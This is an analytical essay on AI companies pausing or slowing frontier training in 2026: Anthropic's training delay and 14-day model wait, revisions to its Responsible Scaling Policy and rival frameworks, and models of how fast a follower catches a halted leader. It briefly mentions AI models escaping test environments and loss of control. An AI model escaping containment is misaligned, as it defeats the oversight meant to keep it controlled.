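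The fourth measure, the 14-day wait, covers research that would make future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), so Anthropic could presumably still use the new model for safety work from the first day. Amodei calls the wait experimental and may lengthen it. He suggests 60 to 90 days for the industry as a whole. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters story, presents the difference between the two waits as a sign of how much investors pressure AI companies to keep releasing models.

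Waiting 14 days to use a new model delays research by much less than 14 days, because staff keep using the previous model. If the new model would let them work 25% faster, they would lose about three and a half days of progress in a two-week wait, and roughly two to three weeks in a wait of 60 to 90 days. The short wait gives the company time to examine a model before relying on it, and Amodei argues that even this prevents a new model from starting immediately on its successor. But it barely slows a process that already depends heavily on AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as they would without it.

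In the months before the announcement, Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams responsible for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running the models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was transferring more than 100 others at the time of the announcement, including several senior leaders. If they stay in their new jobs, the transfers may slow the development of Anthropic's models more than the six weeks do, because the teams that build them will still be smaller after pretraining starts.

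Anthropic said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and The Straits Times says the delay helped. But pretraining had been due in November, so by November 30 the delay had lasted about four weeks at most. Some of the repairs probably began earlier, because Anthropic had been moving product engineers to security work since April, about 150 of them by September. The total also doesn't show how many of the issues would have mattered to a thief.

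### How investors, politicians and critics reacted

Anthropic had been a public company for eleven days. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company had raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Its share price rose on 30 November, by about 7% at the opening and about 8% soon afterwards, to $98.85, which suggests that shareholders did not punish its caution.

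The rise is weak evidence that investors liked the delay. The share price was already recovering before the announcement, when it works out at about $91.50. The previous week it had dipped below the $83 at which Anthropic first sold the shares. Nolan notes that rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI, and some buyers may have cared more about those. A safer conclusion is that a six-week delay did not frighten investors. They might respond differently to a delay of six months, or to one that let a competitor take Anthropic's customers.

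The politics had changed since the spring. By September, members of Congress were urging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a law to force a pause. Berkowitz suggested that public restraint might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with rules set by others. Democrats won the House in November after a campaign in which voters turned against AI and data centres. Their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had already promised to make regulation a priority.

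Amodei used the announcement to ask for legislation. One proposal would block developers from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match. Johnson reports that Amodei preferred this to limits on computing power for research because it gives companies a reason to build safer models. Such a law would hold Anthropic's American rivals to a stricter version of what it had just done alone, so Anthropic would lose less by slowing. Someone with Sacks's suspicions could still call that regulatory capture, but unlike in September, Anthropic had now accepted some of the losses from slowing before any law required it.

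Many safety advocates had lost patience with Anthropic before the announcement. On the day of its stock market debut, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of the proposed legislation but objects to the strategy behind Anthropic's voluntary steps. Anthropic tries to stay at the frontier so that its good practices will spread, but Mowshowitz argues that this pushes rivals to build superintelligence faster. He thinks the strategy isn't worth that risk because even Anthropic's practices are "woefully inadequate". On that view, a six-week delay by a company that otherwise intends to stay at the frontier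 changes little.

The announcement partly meets Adler's September request for predictable pacing. The 14-day wait applies to every new model that advances the frontier, so others can plan around it, and evaluators inside the company can check it. The training delay is less predictable because Anthropic chose the date and will itself judge whether it has made enough progress.

### Proactive, but under pressure

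Amodei's November essay argued for slowing down before something goes wrong, and the delay is the clearest case so far of a leading developer postponing training on those terms. Anthropic says that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one led to it. But the company was under pressure from protesters, former employees and a Congress about to change hands. It may also have learned things that made its weights more worth stealing, such as the weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic's statement doesn't rule out such a discovery as a reason for the delay, since a discovery is not a security incident, but nobody has shown that it played a part. The delay was therefore "proactive" only in the sense that no accident forced the company to act.

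The August pause was also partly preventive. One of the two reasons OpenAI gave was Astra's possible hacking ability, a warning about harm that had not happened yet. Stopping because of such a warning is closer to what advocates of pacing want than stopping to fix a security failure. OpenAI acted on both reasons at once, so it is impossible to tell whether it would have paused over the warning without the attack.

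It is less clear whether the other large developers slowed down. Musk and Hassabis had endorsed pacing in September but had not named a training run they would delay. Meta had reported a test-environment escape similar to Anthropic's, and some of its employees had signed the July petition. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having a similar moment of doubt, but this was a reporter's impression during a hectic weekend, not a survey of Chinese laboratories. Companies rarely publish their training schedules, so any of these developers could have postponed a run or brought one forward without outsiders noticing.

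The same secrecy makes Anthropic's sacrifice hard to measure. Its next model may arrive six weeks late, or the company may make up some of that time by preparing the run better. The run might not have been ready in November anyway. Apart from Anthropic's staff, the evaluators now working inside the company are best placed to find out.

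## Why did companies withdraw promises to stop on their own?

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its best-known promise to pause training, about six months before it disclosed its first training pause of that year. The promise had been in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, since September 2023. The new version of the policy, 3.0, requires Anthropic to delay only in a few situations that depend on its rivals. OpenAI had already allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor behaved recklessly.

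### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) built the first RSP around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level set out the protections needed for models that posed a given degree of danger. Anthropic put its own models of the time at ASL-2, because their knowledge of weapons was too patchy to help an attacker much. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. "Catastrophic" meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

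Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models grew more capable faster than it could protect them. It would test for warning signs at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts better methods, and at least every three months. If a model showed a warning sign before the next level's protections were ready, Anthropic would stop training it. If the model had already reached the next level, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

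Anthropic had ruled out, in a footnote, relaxing a model's safety level just because other companies' models were equally dangerous, since that could start a "race to the bottom". The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state rushing towards a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent, and even then Anthropic would consult governments first.

Anthropic said in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government's interest in such policies, that it was "unilaterally adopting" the RSP. It called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable part. People who took the RSP as a promise to stop alone therefore understood it much as Anthropic had described it.

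### How the exceptions widened

Anthropic revised the policy three times before replacing it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that version 2.0, from October 2024, greatly widened the exception for emergencies. In 2023 the exception had covered only an approaching global catastrophe. Under version 2.0, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protection. According to a footnote in version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the reasoning was that Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger. If it did so, Anthropic would have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the American government to regulate. The policy's main text still called it a public commitment not to train or deploy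 dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic also dropped or narrowed some obligations shortly before they would have applied. In 2023 it promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. It dropped that rule in March 2025, explaining that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. On 14 May 2025, the same month it first switched on ASL-3 protections, it removed sophisticated insiders, such as employees skilled enough to steal a model, from the list of threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees capable of theft hardly changed the risk. That may well be right, but Anthropic was setting a security standard that it had to meet itself.

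The RSP still changed what Anthropic did. Under its rules, staff spent almost a week testing whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help with biological weapons. In the announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says that the RSP pushed it to build better filters against requests for chemical and biological weapons, and that the ASL-3 protections came at a reasonable cost.

### What version 3.0 removed and what it kept

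Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops the general promise to pause and separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 protections. The stronger measures, including security good enough to stop most state-backed thieves, are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

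Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's new policy reverses the default. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead, so it may go ahead even if no competitor has done anything reckless.

In exchange, Anthropic promised more openness. Every three to six months it now publishes a report on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it grades itself on but does not treat as binding. If it decides to proceed largely because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the report must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body meant to protect the company's mission. Otherwise, the chief executive and one designated officer decide.

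An appendix sets out how Anthropic will respond to its competitors. Two of its commitments can require a delay, and both concern "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon catch up, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. Anthropic also promises to make a serious effort to copy any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, but this doesn't necessarily require a delay.

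These commitments apply when Anthropic would lose least by slowing down, which is when it is far ahead or everyone else is careful too. They do not require a delay when several companies are close together and one is careless, the case in which people disagree most about stopping alone. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July. On 2 April it added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too, a change it called mostly a clarification. On 29 April it allowed the Trust to demand outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

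Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 8 July 2026, counted a model as highly capable if it might be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A model also counted if AI progress might double, plausibly because of automated research, compared with the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much. Anthropic added that it would not count a case in which AI help only kept progress steady while other sources of progress slowed. The near doubling from AI's help that METR estimated in November would therefore not trigger the appendix on its own under July's wording, because overall progress would also have to be about twice as fast as the earlier record.

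### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind left themselves a way out

OpenAI added its own clause about rivals in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. The *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a system with dangerous abilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm this and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* summarised the idea as "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line at the time.

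| Policy | What a rival must do first | What the company may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Threaten imminent global catastrophe | Loosen its limits after consulting governments |
| Anthropic, 2024–25 | Pass a danger threshold, or come close, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its safeguards, admit the overall risk and lobby for regulation |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Develop or release a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Lower its safeguards openly, but keep them stronger than the rival's |
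| Anthropic, 2026 | Nothing | Proceed without the safeguards it recommends to the industry, and report the risk |

OpenAI's clause was stricter than Anthropic's at the time. Anthropic's clause let it lower its safeguards based on a forecast that a rival was about to pass a threshold, and set no minimum for them. If every developer had OpenAI's rule, none could undercut the others, because each would have to keep stronger safeguards than its least careful rival. But a single developer without the rule could still lead all the others to weaken their safeguards almost to its own level.

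OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its safety advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI could therefore release a model partly because a competitor had been careless, without announcing that it had lowered its own standards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision either way.

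Google DeepMind made its policy conditional in broader terms. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommended its safeguards to the whole industry and warned that it might adopt them only if others adopted similar ones. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is closer to this approach than to Anthropic's 2023 policy.

OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safer project that was close to AGI, and to assist it instead, seems to have lapsed more quietly. OpenAI had left the details to case-by-case agreements and gave only a typical trigger, which included a better-than-even chance of success. In April 2026 its chief executive published a new statement of principles (Altman, 2026, *Our principles*). According to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* (2026), the new principles completely reverse OpenAI's position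 on competition and omit the promise.

### Why a promise to stop gets harder to keep

Anthropic's promise could have been sincere in 2023 and still failed in 2026. A company that promises to stop under certain conditions benefits immediately, because it can recruit people who worry about AI, answer its critics and show governments a model for regulation. The drawbacks come later, if the conditions are ever met. Anthropic's tests in 2023 showed that its models were clearly below ASL-3, so the promise did not stop any of the company's work at the time.

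Anthropic then grew on the expectation that its models would get better. Investors put money into that growth, and customers built products on Claude. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that the senior employees who had vouched for the RSP were now worth at least tens of millions of dollars. A pause now threatened the plans of many people, including those who would have to order it, when it would only have inconvenienced a small company.

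It also turned out to be hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Claude began passing most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

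In May 2025 Anthropic resolved this doubt in favour of caution and applied the ASL-3 safeguards. This was feasible because it expected ASL-3 security to occupy about 5–10% of its employees. The next levels could be much harder to meet. RAND describes a security standard, SL5, that would stop the most capable state hackers, and considers it "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies. If Anthropic had declared that a model needed that kind of protection, it might have had to stop until someone invented it.

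A company in that position has a strong reason to conclude that its model has not crossed the threshold. It also runs the tests, interprets the results and can change the rules. Under Anthropic's RSP, the chief executive and the responsible officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic kept its promise when that required hiring security staff and building filters, but rewrote it before it could require the company to stop development.

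### Did Anthropic break its word?

Anthropic's main defence is the usual argument against stopping alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

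Williams and Freund add a defence based on honesty. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise, pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, in which case it would be tempted to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly. They prefer the third option, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They also report Anthropic's point that the old rules gave it an incentive not to admit that a model was dangerous.

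These are good reasons not to keep the promise in 2026, but a weaker excuse for making it in 2023. Anthropic's footnote from that year shows that it foresaw competitors with dangerous models and decided that they did not justify breaking the promise. The change was partly political, since Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in by the time the strictest safeguards became necessary, but it could have made that a condition in the policy.

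The critics' best evidence is what Anthropic's staff said while the promise stood. Much of it appears in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (1 April 2026). Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, answered a complaint that the RSP did not make clear when the company would pause by saying that the conditions were "very clear" and that such complaints were lazy. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses had himself bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic could not move them.

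Drake Thomas, another employee, thinks the critics quote Hubinger out of context but largely accepts their complaint. Thomas wrote that the original text and many employees had presented a "much more ironclad" view of the commitments than version 3 reflects, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement", including his own. He also disclosed that, from January 2025, staff could follow early discussion of something like version 3. Two months later, Anthropic published version 2.1, which still described the RSP as a public commitment not to train dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The board approved the change only shortly before its announcement, but employees had reason to doubt the promise for over a year while outsiders were still relying on it.

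Hardly anyone argued that Anthropic should stop training simply because it had once said it would. Habryka, who does want it to stop, called the old RSP unworkable and thought abandoning it was right. He also thought people who break promises should face consequences, even when breaking them is the best remaining choice. Mowshowitz agreed, and gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it needed to break the old rules.

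Critics had accused Anthropic of abandoning a promise before the dispute over the RSP. Ruben Bloom, who works on LessWrong with Habryka, recalls employees saying in 2022 that Anthropic was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capability. Anthropic later built some of the most capable models in the world, and employees denied that it had ever made such a promise. The critics' case is weaker here because, as Habryka concedes, most of the evidence is private. The closest public evidence is Anthropic's explanation that it held back the first Claude to avoid speeding up the field, but that concerned only one model. By March 2025 the company was writing that it had cared about risk since its founding "as we push the boundaries of AI capability". Mowshowitz doubts that there was ever a strict promise, but argues that Anthropic knew people were choosing jobs and allegiances because they thought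 there was one, and did nothing to correct them.

Both disputes make Anthropic's later commitments less believable, including those in the new appendix. Mowshowitz proposes that the company say it "intends" to do things. Yet Anthropic has slowed down more since it withdrew the promise than while the promise was in force. Its best-documented delay under the old RSP lasted less than two weeks, while at least three since then have lasted several weeks or more. More capable models and the summer's incidents explain much of the difference, so it isn't evidence that withdrawing the promise helped, but it does suggest that a company's formal promises are a poor guide to when it will stop.

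In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and significantly hurt itself by doing so. The delay to pretraining is a borderline case because it is unclear how much it hurt the company. He also wrote that he had more hope for a company taking a stand now than for one promising to take a stand later, and the events of 2026 fit that view well.

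### What could make a promise hold

Outside auditors would address the problem of a company judging itself, but Anthropic's policy so far gives them a small role. It requires outside review only when a model is highly capable and the public risk report leaves out important information, or when the Trust requests a review. The reviewers publish their opinion but cannot stop a release. A separate yearly review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. Auditors with full access could make it embarrassing to ignore a dangerous result. They could not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, because it did so by openly changing the rule.

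Only a law can stop a company from rewriting its own rule when following it becomes expensive. California, New York and the European Union already require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. But companies can keep their bolder promises out of the documents they write for regulators. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is separate from its Preparedness Framework, which covers practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". The European code of practice comes closer to a duty to stop. Companies that sign it agree to proceed only if they find the risks acceptable, though each company makes that judgment itself.

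A law that named specific safeguards and had an independent judge would bind Anthropic's rivals too, removing the company's main reason for withdrawing its promise to stop. Williams and Freund argued in March that, by its own logic, Anthropic should campaign harder for such rules. The legislation Amodei requested in November would be a step toward them.

Until there is such a law, a company could bind itself through its governing documents. At present Anthropic's board must consult the Trust before changing the RSP, but can overrule the Trust. Anthropic could require the Trust's consent to any weakening, or a six-month delay before a weaker rule took effect. Either would have made February's rewrite harder, though a trust that shared the board's view would have approved it anyway. Such arrangements also depend on who has the final say. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn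 about advanced AI, recalls that Demis Hassabis turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold it to Google partly for the promise of an ethics board. In Yudkowsky's account, Google, which by then owned DeepMind, did not keep that promise.

A company can instead make its promise conditional on rivals' conduct, which makes the promise easier to keep. A company is more likely to pause if its competitors have to pause too. But if all of them write the same condition, each can wait for the others, and none can check whether the rest have stopped. Anthropic's appendix has this weakness, which the company could partly fix by saying in advance what evidence would satisfy it and who would judge that evidence.

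A company can also choose promises that never become so burdensome. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing or investment for Anthropic's safety goals, and board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level. Anthropic's 14-day wait is similar because it imposes a small burden with every model. The 2023 promise required almost no sacrifice for two years and then threatened Anthropic's place at the frontier. Small, regular promises are easier to keep, but partly because they slow a company down much less.

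## How long can a leader slow down before a rival catches up?

Anthropic's 2026 policy can require it to delay a highly capable model while it has a significant lead, so the length of that delay depends on how long the lead lasts after Anthropic stops.

Suppose one developer is six months ahead of the next and neither learns anything from the other. If the leader stops, the best AI system in existence stays the same for six months, until the follower catches up and overtakes it. If the follower stops instead, the frontier doesn't slow at all, though a developer in second or third place may have other good reasons to slow down.

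### Why a halted leader stays ahead longer than its lead

Followers learn from a leader by training on answers from its public models, reading its papers, and sometimes stealing its methods. Researchers call this diffusion, and it makes a follower look faster than it would be alone.

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the American lead over China at four to eight months. But it estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying them.

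Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model around that judgement. In the simplest version from Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower's monthly progress is its own research plus a fixed share of the remaining gap:

d*F*/d*t* = *a* + *δG*

*F* is the follower's capability, *a* is the speed of its own research, *G* is the gap to the leader, and *δ* is the share of that gap the follower closes each month by copying.

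Suppose a follower is six units of capability behind and advances one unit a month. It gets 0.8 of that unit by copying and 0.2 from its own research, so *δ* is 0.8 divided by 6, or about 13% a month. When the leader halts, the follower at first continues at full speed because it still has plenty to copy. By the time it is three units behind, it advances only 0.6 units a month, and just before it catches up, it advances little more than the 0.2 units a month from its own research. It closes the first half of the gap in under four months and the second half in over eight.

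The general formula for the catch-up time, where *G*₀ is the gap when the leader halts and ln is the natural logarithm, is

catch-up time = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*₀/*a*).

These numbers give a catch-up time of 12 months, twice the leader's six-month lead. Without diffusion, a follower moving at the same steady speed would catch up in six months.

The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, then calculated how much of the follower's progress would have to come from diffusion for the two to be consistent. In the simple version, that share would be 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead, if the catch-up time stayed the same. Gan states that the inputs describe a scenario and that nobody has measured the diffusion share directly.

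Gan's full model adds growth in computing power, which doubles every six months, and feedback from better AI models, which speed up the research that produces their successors. It covers the period from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts at everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion, and the leader could match the follower's own research with 1.7% of its computing power.

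That might describe a rival with few chips, but not OpenAI as a rival to Anthropic. Gan therefore also tried followers that copy less and do more of their own research, while keeping the six-month lag.

| Share of the follower's initial progress from diffusion | Its own research capacity, compared with the leader's | Months to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 |
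| 41% | 42% | 7.6 |
| None | 71% | 6.0 |
| None | 100% | 4.4 |

The follower in the bottom row has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing. It needs less than six months to catch up because it makes the same progress with more chips than the leader had at the time. If it also copied, it would catch up even sooner. So diffusion gives a halted leader extra time only when the follower relies on it instead of doing its own research. A follower with a strong research program of its own catches up sooner than the size of the lead suggests.

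### Slowing down without stopping

In this model, a leader stays ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In the simple example, the leader could slow to a fifth of its former speed and stay ahead indefinitely. In the full model, it could cut back even further. It normally spends half its computing power on making models more capable, but it could keep its lead with about 0.9%. If it spends only 0.5% on this and a quarter on safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

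These figures depend on the follower being as weak as Gan assumes, and a leader can stay ahead while its lead shrinks. If the leader in the simple example ran at half speed, the gap would shrink from six units towards 2.25. The follower could then catch it within seven months of a halt instead of 12. A company that slows down now therefore has less time for a complete halt later, when it might need one.

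A pause may also delay the leader's later progress by less than the length of the pause. In the companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) explains that a developer whose computing power keeps growing can start a year late and still match its original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, so the other three eighths could go to safety. Gan's equations imply that if the developer went back to using half, a 12-month halt at the start would delay the end of the 18-month climb by only about five months.

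A leader that is overtaken can also regain its lead. In one of Gan's scenarios, the leader halts for three years and the follower passes it, but the leader still reaches the top first because the follower has nobody left to copy. Both results require the halted developer to keep adding chips at the old rate, which investors might not pay for. The second also requires a weak follower.

### How a careful leader can raise the total risk

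In Gan's model, the leader's caution does not always make the world safer. The model uses a hazard rate, which is the chance of a catastrophe (a disastrous failure or a loss of control over AI) in a given month if none has happened yet. Each developer raises the hazard rate by running powerful AI models and by training stronger ones. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later AI model less dangerous.

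Gan tested several rules for the leader while the follower kept racing. A risk ceiling makes the leader slow down whenever its monthly risk would exceed a limit. A model lag lets the leader use models for research only once they reach a certain age, and Anthropic's 14-day wait is a very short version of that rule. If nobody else were developing AI, the ceiling would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the lag to 68%. With a racing follower, both rules raise the probability of catastrophe.

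| What the leader does | Probability of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | If both carry on until they finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 99% |
| Halts for 12 months at the start and moves research computing to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Spends 5% of its computing power on capability research and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Obeys a risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for research | 87% | 97% |

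The ceiling and the lag slow the leader mostly near the end, when its models are most dangerous. This gives the follower time to catch up, with equally dangerous models and less safety knowledge. The world then spends longer with two developers of dangerous models instead of one, and the follower's share of the total rises from 13 percentage points in a race to 47 under the ceiling. An early halt does better because the follower is still far from the dangerous stage, and the leader uses the months of the halt to learn things that protect it later.

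The value of slowing down depends on when the leader does it and how it uses the time. If the leader uses all its computing power to serve customers during the 12 months, the probability of catastrophe is 71%, barely lower than in a race.

The result depends mostly on whether the first developer to finish ends the danger from everyone else. The first column of probabilities assumes that it somehow does, for example by using its AI to defend against the other developer's, so any delay near the finish keeps the world exposed for longer. In the second column, the follower keeps going until it finishes too, and the ceiling and the lag no longer raise the risk. But a halt by the leader alone doesn't help much, because the follower goes through its own dangerous period later. Gan also assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader at full speed. If it learned equally fast,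 the 94% for the 12-month halt would fall to 62%. If it kept its slower safety programme but also adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the figure would be 47%. A leader that slows down therefore has good reason to publish its safety research, even if it keeps everything else secret.

The AI Futures Project reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about timing. It most wants to slow down late, when the danger is greatest and AI systems are capable enough to help make their successors safe. Both conclusions can be right, because slowing down late does more for safety, but a leader can do it without losing its lead only if its follower is far behind or has agreed to slow down too.

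### How far apart the leading companies are

Gan's six-month figure is for rival countries, and the gaps between leading companies are probably smaller. The available estimates mostly compare single abilities. Epoch AI's figures put OpenAI four or five months behind Claude Mythos Preview at exploiting software flaws, but the two companies were level within five weeks on other tests. These results and the companies' separate discoveries in cryptography suggest a gap of between a few weeks and five months, and the leading company may differ by ability.

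Public releases are also a poor guide to a rival's progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that its progress had not sped up, apart from one jump at Mythos. The acceleration is clear only when its unreleased models are included. The same could be true of OpenAI or Google, so a company that believes it is ahead may be comparing its own unreleased model with a rival's older, public one.

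By Gan's formula, a leader four months ahead of a follower that has equal computing power and does no copying could halt for about 3.2 months before the follower drew level. A leader two months ahead could halt for about 1.8 months. Anthropic's six-week training delay would not let the follower catch up in either case, but a complete halt of six months would in both.

### Why a month of delay now costs more

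A developer that doubles its rate of improvement loses twice as much progress by stopping for a month. Anthropic appears to be in this situation. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

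According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), progress on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. On that estimate, Anthropic would have sped up to only about 1.2 times its old pace without that help.

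The evidence is hard to check. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it was withholding confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks that followers could benefit from what it knows.

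The acceleration's effect on catch-up time depends on whether rivals share it. In the simple example, doubling the speed of the follower's own research cuts its catch-up time from 12 months to just over eight. If AI also doubled the follower's copying speed, the time would fall to six months. If only Anthropic has sped up, its rivals need as long as before to cover a given gap, but by slowing down Anthropic gives up a lead that would otherwise have kept growing. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models, which might mean those developers have sped up less. METR offered different explanations, including that Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks.

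The acceleration may also reinforce itself. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this study, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Progress comes from more computing power for training as well as better methods, so doubling total progress requires finding better methods two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so their own work has to speed up by roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra settles on about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty, because new ideas also get harder to find. If each new model adds to the acceleration, a developer that postpones one model also postpones the help it would have had with the next.

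Under the equations in Gan's scenario, about a quarter of the total progress over the 18 months comes in the last month, around 19 times as much as in the first. A leader that halts for a month near the end would therefore lose far more progress than one that halts now.

METR's finding could also trigger Anthropic's promise. Before its stock market debut, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the RSP's threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already has. But the promise requires clear evidence of a lead, and Anthropic could plausibly say it lacks that evidence because the gaps between companies are so uncertain.

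### Does a leader's halt slow everyone down?

Supporters of slowing alone argue that followers slow down too when the leader stops giving them new things to copy. This is partly true of a long halt in the simple example. If the leader halts for a year, the follower takes 12 months to cover what would normally take it six, so it is delayed by six months, half as long as the leader.

A short halt has much less effect. After six weeks, the follower has still advanced about 90% as far as it would have otherwise, so it has lost only about four days, because it started six months behind and still has things to copy. The leader has to give up most of its lead before its halt slows the follower much.

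The argument is also weaker for one company than for a whole country. If Anthropic stops, followers can still learn from OpenAI and Google. They would have too little to learn from only if all three slowed together, as they might under an American law.

The catch-up time also depends on which part of its work the leader stops, because rivals can keep copying any AI model that stays on sale. In Gan's full model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5.

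Better security could offset some of the lead that a developer loses by pausing. The AI Futures Project argues that American companies are so poorly protected against state hackers that, if they race to superhuman AI, China might have it right after they do. Going more slowly while improving security could even give them a larger lead when they reach it. Anthropic's November delay could help, but only if the company secures its systems sooner than it would have while training.

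## What does a developer lose by falling behind?

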